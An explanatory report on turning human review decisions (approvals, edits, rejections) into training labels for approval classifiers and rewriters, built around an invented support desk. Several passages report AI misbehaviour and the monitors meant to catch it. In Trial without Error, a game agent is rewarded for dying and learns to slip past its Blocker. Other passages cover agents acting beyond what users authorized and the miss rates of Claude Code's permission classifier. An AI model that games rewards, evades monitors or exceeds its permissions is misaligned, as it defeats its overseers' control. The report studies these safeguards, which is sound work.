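# Training AI systems on human review decisions: approvals, edits and rejections as labels

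## How human review works and what it records

In human review of AI output, often called "human in the loop", an AI system writes a message or proposes an action, and a person decides what happens to it before it takes effect. Support desks use it for replies and refunds, and programming tools use it for commands that change files or databases. The person approves, edits or rejects the proposal, and the software usually logs the decision. These logs provide training data with little extra work, because the reviewer had to make the decision anyway. Developers can use them to train one model to predict which proposals a reviewer will reject and another to predict the corrected text. How well either model works depends on what an approval, edit or rejection is evidence of, which is often less than it appears from the log.

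This report uses an invented support desk, with invented figures, as its example throughout. A shop sells household goods online, an AI system drafts a reply to each customer's question, and a member of staff reviews the draft. Of every 1,000 drafts, 800 need no change and 200 have some fault, whether or not the reviewer notices it. Ten of the 200 have a serious fault, such as promising a large refund to the wrong person.

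### One reply, from question to sending

A customer writes that her lamp arrived with a cracked base and asks whether she can send it back and who pays the postage. The system looks up her order and the shop's returns policy and passes both, with her message, to the language model that writes the draft, called the drafting model. Everything the model receives is called the context. The draft tells her that she has 30 days to return the lamp and must pay the postage herself. Under the policy, the shop pays the postage for damaged goods, so the draft has a fault. The reviewer corrects the sentence about postage, adds that a replacement leaves the warehouse tomorrow, and sends the reply. The version the customer receives is called the final text.

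A complete review record of this exchange would look like this:

| Field | Entry for the lamp reply |
|---|---|
| Context | The customer's message, her order, and the returns policy as it stood that day |
| Draft | "You have 30 days to return the lamp. Please pay the return postage." |
| Decision | Edit |
| Final text | "You have 30 days to return the lamp. We pay the postage. A replacement leaves our warehouse tomorrow." |
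| Reviewer | Staff member 14 |
| Time taken | 48 seconds from opening the draft to sending |
| Stated reason | "Wrong policy", chosen from a list |

The draft and the final text together make an edit pair. The context is the easiest entry to lose. If the shop changes its returns policy in March and the record links only to the current version, a model trained in April will learn from January's corrections paired with the wrong policy. The sentence about the replacement poses a different problem, because the drafting model was never given that fact. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that only 54.8% of 2,760 human support replies had no unresolved claims or questions when checked against the knowledge base and tool records.

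Existing products keep only some of these fields. Google Cloud's *AnswerRecord*, a data format for suggestions to human support agents, has fields for whether and when a suggestion appeared on the agent's screen, whether and when the agent clicked it, and whether it was wrong, partly right or fully right. For conversation summaries, it also has fields for when the agent began composing, when the agent submitted the text, and the submitted text itself. The display field is important because without it, a suggestion that never reached the screen looks the same as one the agent read and chose not to use.

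Zendesk, which sells support-desk software, defines its acceptance rate as suggestions accepted divided by suggestions shown, and its dashboard counts the rest as ignored. Ignoring a suggestion is weaker evidence that it was bad than rejecting it, because the agent may already have been halfway through typing a reply. The acceptance rate also doesn't show what the agent did to the text afterwards. In January 2026 a product manager, replying in Zendesk's *Agent feedback in Copilot auto assist*, announced logs of what the system suggested, who accepted it and what they edited.

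The richest of these records comes from a pilot at Airbnb, described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Forty support agents annotated more than 5,000 live cases, about 11 a day each. For each case, the system retrieved relevant documents and showed the agent two candidate replies. The agent marked which reply was better and by how much, recorded whether they adopted it and why, scored the documents for relevance, and named any missing knowledge. People and a language model then checked the annotations against what the agent had sent, and those that passed filtering were used for retraining.

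Those checks are a reason to be cautious about anything reviewers report about their own decisions. The agreement score for adoption was 0.775, higher than the 0.721 of the earlier offline process but still far from 1. When the draft and the final text are both saved, software can compare them instead of relying on what the agent ticked.

### The three decisions and the cases that blur them

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a widely used library for building AI agents, defines each decision by what happens to an action awaiting permission. If the reviewer approves, the action runs exactly as proposed, for instance by sending an email as written. If the reviewer edits, the action is changed before it runs, perhaps by correcting the recipient. If the reviewer rejects, the action is skipped, with or without a message explaining why. LangChain also has a "respond" option,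 which lets a person answer a question from the agent. A developer should keep these answers out of the labels because they are not judgments of a draft.

These definitions don't cover every case, such as an approval recorded because no reviewer responded in time. Apache Airflow, a tool that schedules data and AI tasks, lets the developer choose whether an expired review counts as a failure (the default), an approval or a rejection (*Single prompts*). The documentation for Agno, an agent framework, gives an example in which a report is approved automatically after ten minutes, and recommends automatic approval where the risk is low and delay would cause problems. Such an approval is not evidence about the draft, though the policy may be sensible. The record should mark it separately, as Apache Airflow does with a timeout status (*Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*), or at least include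 a field for the person who responded, which Apache Airflow also stores.

Bulk approval is harder to spot, because a person did click. A reviewer at the shop might select 40 short replies about delivery times, read three and approve them all, and the log would show 40 approvals. Warlock.js' *Human in the loop*, from a small software framework, describes a variant in which approving one action can also approve later uses of the same tool in that session. LangChain's default mode groups waiting actions into one request but requires a separate decision on each. A shared batch number in the record would let a developer discount approvals that arrived together. Single approvals also need some discounting, because reviewers often approve by habit.

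Reviewers sometimes edit a suggestion before clicking "Approve". Webex's contact-centre software lets agents modify the details of a suggested action before they approve it, and keeps an audit trail of the original and the changes. If only the click reached the training data, the lamp reply would count as an approval, and a model would learn that customers should pay postage on broken goods. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, avoid this problem by treating every case as an edit and calling it an "empty edit" when the text is unchanged. This method is simple, but it puts a deleted comma in the same category as a corrected refund. In Airflow's review loop, a reviewer can also ask for changes and receive a new draft, so an approval may apply to a later version. Airflow stores every version and all feedback, so a developer can match the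 decision to the right text.

A rejection without a reason is the least informative of all. The draft may have been wrong, or it may have been fine but the customer had since phoned, or the reviewer found it quicker to write a new reply than to fix this one. A filter can easily miss such rejections. The sample code in Microsoft's *Build active learning from human feedback* includes one intended to keep only rejections with a clear rationale. It keeps a rejection if the category differs from "other" or the comment is longer than 20 characters. A rejection with no category passes because a missing category also differs from "other".

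### What a short list of reasons adds

Wikipedia has a feature that suggests links for new editors to add to articles. When an editor rejects a suggestion, a dialog offers four reasons, which the editor can close without choosing. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add a link*, a page on the project's public task tracker, gives the counts for newcomers on desktop computers:

| Reason for rejecting the link | Rejections | Share |
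|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone knows what it is | 2,732 | 53.0% |
| Linking to wrong article | 1,377 | 26.7% |
| Other | 688 | 13.0% |
| Text should include more or fewer words | 378 | 7.3% |

The shares on mobile were much the same. Newcomers' reasons for rejecting suggestions distinguished accurate but pointless links from wrong ones, which a count of rejections would not have done. The two problems need different fixes. The analyst proposed suggesting fewer links to things everyone knows and giving editors an easy way to change a link's target. The team could also select only the "wrong article" cases and have people check up to 100 from each of five Wikipedias for a better target. Showing people a list of reasons may also affect their decisions. In user tests described on Wikimedia Phabricator, seeing the reasons seemed to make people think more critically about their choices.

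Microsoft's version for business use is a dropdown of rejection reasons, such as "wrong policy interpretation", "outside agent authority" and "insufficient context". Microsoft says this adds three seconds per rejection, but its figures are for a sample company, Adventure Works, and are best read as illustrative. The support desk could manage with five entries: wrong policy, wrong fact about the order, wrong tone, no reply needed, and other. "No reply needed" is worth including because it identifies rejections that aren't evidence of a bad draft.

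The timing of the reviewer's input also matters for some kinds of information. Zhao and colleagues compared annotation during a case with annotation afterwards on about 2,000 cases. Agreement on missing knowledge was 76.5% when agents noted it immediately and 63.9% when they noted it later. The delay made almost no difference for preference, adoption and document relevance.

### Ratings, paid comparisons and later outcomes

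Support software also collects other feedback, such as ratings, that ends up in the same database as review decisions, and a developer should keep the two separate. A rating is an opinion on a reply, often from the customer who received it. Microsoft warns that some customers give low ratings because they disliked the outcome, and some give high ratings to factually wrong replies. The lamp customer would have no way of knowing that the shop's policy entitled her to free postage.

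In a paid comparison, an annotator reads two answers and marks the better one. Misra and colleagues argue that edits have an advantage here, because users edit text they need themselves and so have a stake in getting it right. This argument applies only partly to a support desk, where the reviewer is an employee working through a queue and someone else has to use the reply. A comparison also labels one answer as better even when neither is fit to send. The Airbnb pilot provides some evidence that this matters. Training on clearly preferred replies raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. When Zhao and colleagues kept only preferred replies that the agent had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation accuracy was 0.137.

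An outcome is something that happens after a reply is sent, such as a complaint, a returned parcel or a second message about the same problem. Zendesk reports outcomes such as waiting and resolution times. Outcomes can reveal a fault that the reviewer missed, but they also depend on couriers, stock and the customer's patience. Because they arrive days later, the support desk needs an identifier that links each outcome to its review record.

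### The approval classifier and the rewriter

The approval classifier takes a context and a draft and gives a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that a reviewer would edit or reject the draft. It learns from labels, which are the answers attached to past examples. The label on the lamp draft, for example, is "edited". The desk picks a threshold and sends every draft that scores above it to a person, so that staff review the drafts most likely to need their attention.

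Suppose for the moment that reviewers catch every fault and change nothing else. Two possible thresholds might then give these results per 1,000 drafts (the numbers are again illustrative):

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts sent to review, of 200 | 150 | 100 |
| Sound drafts sent to review, of 800 | 100 | 20 |
| Precision | 60% | 83% |
| Recall | 75% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 12.5% | 2.5% |
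| False-negative rate | 25% | 50% |

Precision is the share of drafts sent to review that are faulty, which is 150 of 250 at the lower threshold. Recall is the share of faulty drafts that the classifier sends to review, which is 150 of 200 at the same threshold. The false-negative rate is the share of faulty drafts it misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound drafts it sends to review. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 means 130 fewer reviews but lets 50 more faulty drafts through. Every fault counts equally in these rates, whether it is a clumsy greeting or a misdirected refund. At 75% recall, the 50 faulty drafts that the classifier misses could include all ten serious ones.

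A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often reviewers change drafts. Of 100 drafts with a score of 0.2, for example, reviewers should change about 20. If they change 40, the scores are too low, even if they rank the drafts in the right order. Airflow has an experimental feature that uses a threshold without a trained classifier, sending an output to review when the model's own reported confidence falls below a set minimum. An approval classifier has the advantage of basing its scores on what reviewers did with earlier drafts.

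The rewriter takes a context and a draft and predicts the corrected text. A desk can use it to repair a draft before the reviewer opens it, or to offer the reviewer a correction. A general language model can do this from written instructions alone. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), such a model receives the request, a record of the work and the draft reply, and revises the reply once before it goes out. Training on edit pairs is meant to add the corrections that this desk's reviewers make. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a related system that logs each AI-written note before and after a support agent's edit, then uses checked pairs to train the model that writes the notes.

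Misra and colleagues describe three ways to train a drafting model on edits, and the lamp reply can illustrate each. Suppose that in 60% of its drafts about damaged goods, the model writes that the customer must pay the postage, and in 30% it writes that the shop will pay.

Fine-tuning on examples trains the model to imitate the final text by adjusting its internal numbers to make that text more probable. A rewriter can learn the same way, but it receives the draft as well as the context.

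Training on preference pairs uses the draft, the final text and the fact that the reviewer replaced one with the other. It makes the final text more probable relative to the draft. For example, it might change the odds from 60 to 30 in favor of the draft to 60 to 30 in favor of the final text. Misra and colleagues point out that this method suits cases where the reviewer improved the draft but left it well short of ideal, because the final text only has to be better than the draft.

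Reinforcement learning can train the drafting model without a reference answer. The model writes a reply, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards replies that get higher rewards. Misra and colleagues base the reward on how many word fragments a user inserts, deletes or replaces. A reply that needs four such changes would get −4, and an untouched one would get 0. A desk could instead give 1 for every approval and 0 for everything else, but then an automatic approval after ten minutes would count as much as one given after a careful reading.

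## Classifiers that predict what a reviewer will approve

An approval classifier estimates P(reject | context, draft), the probability that a reviewer will reject a draft, given the context and the draft. It predicts the reviewer's behaviour, which may not reflect the draft's quality. If staff at the shop let every wrong sentence about postage through, an accurate classifier will give those drafts a low probability of rejection. The log also contains edits, so the developer first has to decide what counts as a rejection.

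### Choosing what to predict

Suppose that reviewers approve 800 of every 1,000 drafts unchanged, edit 170 and reject 30. These figures are illustrative and assume that reviewers catch every fault and change nothing else. The developer could train the classifier on any of these targets:

| Target | Drafts that count as positive, of 1,000 | Label for the lamp reply |
|---|---|---|
| Outright rejection | 30 | 0 |
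| Anything short of unchanged approval | 200 | 1 |
| Size of the edit | None, since each draft gets a number | 8 words changed |

If only rejections count as failures, the lamp reply is labelled a success even though it stated the wrong policy. The choice between editing and rejecting also depends on which is quicker for the reviewer. Counting every change as a failure fixes this, but in real review work it would also label a reply a failure when the reviewer had only deleted a comma.

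The size of an edit is a reasonable forecast of how much typing a draft will need, so it may help with staffing, but it is a poor measure of harm. In the lamp reply, the reviewer changed eight words. Two corrected the postage policy, and the other six added the news about the replacement, which the drafting model had no way to include. Correcting a refund from 15 to 50 would count as only one changed word.

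A developer can also postpone the choice by training a classifier with three outputs that sum to 1. For the lamp reply, it might give 0.60 for approval, 0.35 for an edit and 0.05 for rejection. Adding the last two gives a 0.40 chance that the reviewer will edit or reject the reply. Before training, a simple program can relabel as approvals any edits that change only punctuation or the greeting.

### Training the classifier

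The developer first removes records that contain no judgment, such as approvals by timeout. The input must then contain only information that existed when the draft appeared. This rule excludes the final text, the time taken and the stated reason, which all come from the review. A classifier that received them would score well in tests, but they don't yet exist when it has to assess a new draft. The reviewer's name is a less obvious case, because the log contains it but the desk may not know in advance who will open the draft.

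The model itself is often a language model whose output layer now produces one number between 0 and 1 instead of the next word. Training adjusts the model to reduce its log loss, a penalty for scores that are far from the labels. With a label y of 1 for a rejected draft and 0 for any other, and a score p, the penalty is:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Log loss suits this task because predicting the true frequency gives the lowest average penalty. When a reviewer rejects a draft, the penalty is 0.11 if the classifier's predicted probability of rejection was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 3.51 if it was 0.03. If reviewers reject 30% of drafts of a certain kind, predicting 0.3 for all of them gives an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5 and 0.76 for predicting 0.1.

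These classifiers are harder to train when rejections are rare. With 30 rejections in 1,000 drafts, a model that gives every draft a score of 0.03 has an average loss of only 0.135. Its scores match the overall rejection rate, but they are no help in choosing between two drafts. A common remedy is to give rejections more weight. For approvals and rejections to count equally in total, each rejection must count about 32 times as much as an approval (970 divided by 30).

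This weighting inflates the scores. A draft with a true 3% chance of rejection now gets about 0.5. The developer can convert a weighted score s back into a probability, where w is the weight:

p = s / (s + w(1 − s))

With a weight of 32, a score of 0.9 becomes a probability of 0.22. Without the conversion, the desk would expect reviewers to reject nine in ten such drafts, when they would reject about two in ten.

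The developer also needs to hold back some records for testing, and should split the records by date because every draft the classifier scores in use will be newer than its training data. The classifier could train on records from January to October, for example, with November for calibration and December for the final test. A random split puts drafts from the same day, and even the same conversation, in both the training and test sets. Suppose the drafting model writes the same wrong delivery date in 40 replies one Tuesday. A random split might put 32 of them in the training set and the other eight in the test set, where the classifier would get credit for recognizing an error it had already seen.

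To calibrate the classifier, the developer compares its November scores with reviewers' decisions and fits a simple curve that corrects the scores. The developer then checks the correction against December's records. This check needs a lot of data because, even with perfectly calibrated scores, the number of rejections among 100 drafts that score 0.2 could easily fall anywhere from 12 to 28 by chance. When rejections are rare, few drafts get high scores, so a small desk may need many months of records to check those scores, which matter most.

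### Why agreement with reviewers misleads

Users of Claude Code, a programming assistant that asks permission before it runs commands, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time without stopping a single command. The support desk has the same problem if it predicts outright rejections, as this illustrative comparison shows:

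| | Model that approves everything | Model that flags 60 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected drafts flagged, of 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Other drafts flagged, of 970 | 0 | 40 |
| Agreement with reviewers | 97% | 95% |

A model that approves every draft agrees with reviewers more often than the model that flags 60 drafts, but it finds none of the rejections. Precision and recall show the difference, since the model that flags 60 drafts finds two-thirds of the rejections and a third of its flags are correct. Any accuracy figure for an approval classifier should therefore appear next to the figure for approving everything.

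Published tests of classifiers trained on approvals from deployed AI agents are hard to find, and the closest recent work uses survey answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant could share with various tools. They then used a language model to predict each person's answers from that person's earlier decisions, some facts about them, and the decisions of people with similar preferences.

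The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. However, participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a program that always allowed sharing would have been right 69% of the time. Without any earlier decisions from the person, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than that program. With answers to one to four queries, it reached 77.7%. The full model also granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, or roughly 350 of 2,319.

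When Wu and colleagues let the model decide only the requests where it was highly confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the model decided just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. Real use would probably be harder, because the data included only answers of "always share" or "never share" and left out cases where people wanted to decide each time. The test questions also came from the same survey as the training questions, not from a later period.

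### Learning from news-site moderators

Comment moderation offers much larger records of real decisions. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos, 2017) used 1.6 million comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports news site, each labelled with the moderators' decision to accept or reject it. The classifier was a neural network that processed each comment word by word, kept a running summary and turned that summary into a probability of rejection. The training comments dated from January 2015 to 6 October 2016, and the test comments from the next five weeks.

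Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured the results with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen rejected comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen accepted one. Guessing gives 50%, and approving every comment does no better. The best network reached 79.6% on the large test set. After training on 100,000 comments, the same network reached 76.2%, while a list of words that often appear in rejected comments reached about 62%. Training the network on more than fourteen times as much data added only about three points.

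Inconsistent labels explain part of this limit. Five annotators each judged 1,500 of the test comments again, and any two of them agreed on 81% of comments on average, but two people who each rejected 22% of comments at random would agree on about 66%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.47.

The same classifier scored 79.7% against the moderators' original decisions on those 1,500 comments and 84.7% against the majority of the five annotators. So some of its apparent mistakes were cases where the moderators' labels differed from a more careful judgment. A support desk could run the same check by having several people review a few hundred old drafts again. Without it, a developer can't tell whether a low score comes from errors in the classifier or in the logged decisions.

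The Gazzetta system was designed to accept low-scoring comments, reject high-scoring ones and send the rest to a moderator. Moderators found setting the score limits confusing, so Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked them what share of comments they could check and calculated the limits from that. When the system decided on half of the comments, 96% of its acceptances and 88% of its rejections matched the majority view of five annotators. When it decided on all of them, the figures were 92% and 48%, so the majority would have accepted more than half of the comments it rejected.

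Later work helped moderators in other ways. *Deeper Attention to Abusive User Content Moderation* (2017), by the same team, used the network to highlight suspicious words without training it on highlighted examples. *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom* (2023) recommended comments that moderators might want to feature.

### Learning when to block an action

A moderator judges finished text, whereas a person who supervises an AI agent judges actions before they happen. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained a classifier on such decisions in three Atari games. A program learned each game by trial and error while a person watched every frame, with the game slowed down, for about four and a half hours. The person blocked any action that would lead to an outcome the researchers had declared catastrophic:

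- In Pong, the player's paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the player shoots its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the player loses a life on the first level.

The software stored every game state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person had blocked it. Saunders and colleagues then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, on these records with log loss. In Space Invaders and Road Runner, they weighted the rare blocked actions so that they counted as much as the safe ones. They set the threshold for blocking low, accepting needless blocks to miss as few catastrophes as possible. The Blocker then took over from the person.

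The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders while the program still learned to play well. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but never to zero. An earlier version of the Blocker had done worse. Dying at the right moment in Road Runner lets a player repeat part of the first level and collect more points, so the program was rewarded for dying. The earlier Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike the Blocker's training examples.

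The researchers then searched the 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent only 20 minutes correcting them and trained the Blocker again. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, though this is one correction in one game. They searched partly by looking at frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human label, and a support desk could do the same with drafts that reviewers approved despite a very high score.

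In Space Invaders, once the person had blocked the program from shooting the left barrier, it stayed at the far left of the screen and hardly ever went near the other barriers, so the data had few examples from there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting them would have taken 70 hours of labelling, so they started some games with the player in the middle or on the right. A review log similarly has few examples of any kind of reply that the drafting model seldom writes.

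They also worked out how much human time such a classifier needs:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, catastrophes became so rare that collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. At the shop, with ten serious faults per 1,000 drafts, collecting 120 examples would require 12,000 reviews, or 160 hours at 48 seconds each. If a better drafting model reduced serious faults to one per 1,000, collecting the same number of these labels, which are the most valuable to the classifier, would take 1,600 hours.

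The Pong Blocker also worked on programs it had not trained with, including one that had learned to seek out the catastrophe. The Road Runner version failed even on the program that supplied its training data, so a desk that replaces its drafting model should test its classifier again. Researchers have since combined blocking with other kinds of human input. *Parenting*, for example, adds human intervention to an algorithm that learns from people's preferences.

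### A classifier that works from written rules

A developer can avoid collecting thousands of labels by giving a general language model a written policy and asking it to judge each action. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

Harmless actions such as reading files and edits inside the user's project skip the check. A language model checks other actions using a long prompt of criteria. The fixed part of the prompt explains how to work out what an action would really do and whether the user authorized it. Customers can change the other three parts, which list what the model should trust, what it should block and which exceptions it should allow. More than twenty default rules block actions such as mass deletion of stored data and switching off logs.

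The model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. When Anthropic included that material, the model did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond the user's request. Extra context can make a classifier worse, so a support desk should test whether each field it adds improves the results.

The check has two stages. A quick yes-or-no answer leans towards blocking, and the model then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged. Anthropic tested the quick stage and the full pipeline on three sets of actions:

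| Test set | Error | Quick stage alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user authorized | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These are the developer's own figures. The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so human review decisions helped to test this classifier instead of training it. That is a sensible use for a small number of denials, but 52 cases leave much uncertainty. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%), which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also lacks harmful actions that nobody noticed.

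A wrongful-block rate of 0.4% can still mean that most blocks are mistakes. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. The pipeline would stop about eight of them and also block about 40 harmless actions. Claude Code lets the agent look for another approach after a block, so a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it lacked information about the user's systems. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation, tested a related ambiguity with 128 prompts that made the user's goal clear but left the permitted scope or level of risk unclear.

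In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. It reported that the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers. In a separate test with artificial attacks, added safeguards reduced misses from 12% to 7%. These figures don't show an improvement on the original 17%, because each comes from a different set of actions.

### How labels and rules cope with a change of policy

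A classifier trained on review decisions can learn standards that nobody has written down. Reviewers at the shop might reject every reply that recommends a certain courier because its parcels keep going missing. The classifier would learn to flag those replies, while a rule-based one would pass them until someone added the rule. Review records also show how often people reject each kind of draft, which calibration requires. A developer who instead uses a language model to apply written criteria still needs records to find out how often reviewers would agree with its verdicts.

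Written rules are easier to update than a learned classifier when policy changes. Suppose the shop decides in March that customers must pay return postage on damaged clearance goods. Someone can change the written rule that afternoon, but the classifier will keep flagging drafts that state the new policy correctly, because reviewers corrected the same sentence all last year. If the desk handles 20 such replies a week, after four weeks it will have only 80 new examples, compared with more than 1,000 old ones.

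Adding the current policy to the classifier's input helps only to a limited extent. If the policy's sentence about postage never changed during the training period, the records have no examples of how decisions change when that sentence does. The developer still needs to use the policy stored in each record to find the records affected by a policy change, then remove or relabel them.

Temporary instructions are harder to trace. Gazzetta sometimes told its moderators to be stricter, for instance during violent events. Moderators rejected about 30% of comments. When different people re-judged 1,500 of the comments, they rejected 22%. Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to the temporary instructions, but the change of reviewers could also have contributed. A classifier trained on the original decisions learns a mixture of the normal and stricter standards.

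Written rules also go out of date if nobody maintains them, and they don't cover cases their writers didn't foresee. After launch, Anthropic added rules about where sensitive data may go and a check on whether the destination of shared code is public or private. Each addition was quick once someone saw the need.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action themselves, others relied on a model's review, and a third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

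The participants who wrote rules blocked excessive actions at a rate 20.1 percentage points below that of people who approved each action and 14.5 points below that of the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the study can't show which feature caused the gap. It does suggest that neither the rules nor the approvals were reliable guidance here, since the rules decided little in advance and a classifier trained on the approvals would have learned to let excessive actions through.

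A desk can combine both methods. Written rules suit the few things that must never happen, such as sending one customer's address to another. Anthropic's auto mode has a comparable category of actions it is designed never to approve, whatever the user requests. The learned classifier can score the remaining drafts, perhaps with the rule-based verdict as one of its inputs. If the written rules pass a draft and the learned classifier flags it, someone should find out why. Reviewers may be applying a standard that nobody has written down, or the labels may predate a policy change.

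## Choosing what to review, and the labels that go missing

A single threshold on the approval classifier's score doesn't account for how much harm each fault would do. It also determines which drafts get labels, because only reviewed drafts receive a decision. The choice of what to review therefore affects both today's customers and next year's training data, and a queue that is good for one can be bad for the other.

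### What one review is worth

A review prevents harm only if the draft has a fault and the reviewer catches it. Its expected value is:

value = p × H × d − c

Here p is the chance that the draft has a fault and H is the harm if the fault reaches the customer. The detection rate d is the share of faulty drafts that reviewers stop or correct when they see them, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose that a review costs $2 and that reviewers catch 80% of faults. Two drafts might compare like this (all figures are illustrative):

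| | Promise of a refund | Clumsy greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault | 2% | 30% |
| Harm if released | $500 | $5 |
| Worth of the review before its cost | $8.00 | $1.20 |
| Value after the $2 cost | $6.00 | −$0.80 |
| Chance of a fault at which review breaks even | 0.5% | 50% |

The refund promise is worth reviewing and the greeting is not, even though the greeting is 15 times as likely to have a fault. The last row, c / (H × d), gives the cut-off for each kind of draft. The cut-off for refunds is a hundred times lower than the one for greetings, so a single cut-off can't serve both. If one reply contains both a refund promise and a doubtful greeting, one $2 review covers both and is worth $7.20 after cost.

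The figure for harm has to come from outside the review log. For a refund, the desk could use the amount the draft promises. For a wrong delivery date, it could use the cost of handling a second message. Rough estimates are often enough. If the refund error cost $250 instead of $500, the review would still be worth $2 more than it costs.

Taking p from the approval classifier is riskier, because its score estimates how often reviewers change a draft, which already includes the detection rate. If 2% of refund promises are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, they correct 1.6%, so a calibrated score would be 0.016. Multiplying that by $500 gives the correct value, $8. Multiplying by 0.8 again would count the detection rate twice and give $6.40.

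Needless edits cause a larger error in the other direction. Suppose reviewers also reword 10% of the sound refund replies because they dislike the phrasing. The score rises to about 0.11, and the review appears to be worth $57 before cost, because the desk prices these edits as if each had prevented a lost refund. The desk can avoid this by training a separate classifier for each costly kind of fault on rejections that state that fault as the reason, provided there are enough examples.

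The value of a review also depends on the detection rate. If reviewers caught only 20% of wrong refunds, reviewing the promise would be worth exactly the $2 it costs, and the desk would gain more from changing how people review than from sending them more drafts.

### Three ways to fill the queue

Suppose staff have time to review 250 of every 1,000 drafts. Ordering the queue by expected harm protects customers best. This means calculating the value of each review and working down from the highest until time runs out or the value falls below zero. If reviews differ in length, the desk should rank them by value per minute. A four-minute refund case worth $6 gives $1.50 a minute, while a 30-second address check worth $2 gives $4 a minute.

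Another option, which machine-learning researchers call active learning, is to review the drafts the classifier is least certain about, those with scores near 0.5. A label on one of these drafts usually improves the classifier more than another approval of a draft it had scored at 0.01. But many uncertain drafts are harmless, like the greetings above, and this queue leaves out every draft the classifier is confident about but wrong. If the shop changes its courier and the drafting model keeps quoting the old delivery times, those drafts may all score 0.02, because reviewers used to approve them.

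Choosing drafts at random is the only one of these methods that shows how many faults there are among all the drafts, though it looks wasteful because most of the drafts chosen will be fine. The other two methods select drafts by their scores, so their results describe only the selected drafts.

Legal document review combines ranking with sampling. Lawyers in a lawsuit may have to find the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands. Software ranks the documents, lawyers code the top ones as relevant or not, and the software learns from their decisions and reranks the rest. When new batches contain hardly anything relevant, the team can stop and check a random sample of what remains. Low-ranked documents can be left until then, but a support desk has to sample as it goes along because unreviewed replies have already gone to customers.

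The desk might use 200 of its 250 reviews on drafts chosen for expected harm, 20 on uncertain drafts and 30 on drafts chosen at random. The review record should include the method that picked each draft and the draft's probability of selection, because nobody can reconstruct these later if the classifier has changed.

### When the reviewer may be wrong too

An uncertain score is a reason to ask a person only if the person is likely to do better. Methods for "learning to defer" account for this by training the system on a human expert's record as well as its own. The system then either makes the decision itself or hands it to the expert. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly train the predictor and the rule for when to defer, using a loss that generalizes the log loss. They aim for a combination that performs better than either the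 model or the expert alone.

Suppose the classifier judges 70% of drafts correctly, whether they are about delivery times or warranties. Reviewers judge 95% of the delivery drafts correctly but only 65% of the warranty drafts, because the warranty terms are technical and most staff have never read them. A queue ordered by uncertainty would treat the two topics the same. A deferral method would send the delivery drafts to reviewers and leave the warranty drafts to the classifier, at least until a specialist could review them.

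To learn where reviewers go wrong, the method needs training cases with both the reviewer's decision and a more trustworthy answer. An ordinary review log has only the decision, and if the developer treats that as the truth, the reviewer is right by definition. The desk would need experts to judge several hundred old cases again. It could keep its classifier, though. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that some later methods keep a fixed model and learn only when to hand over its decisions.

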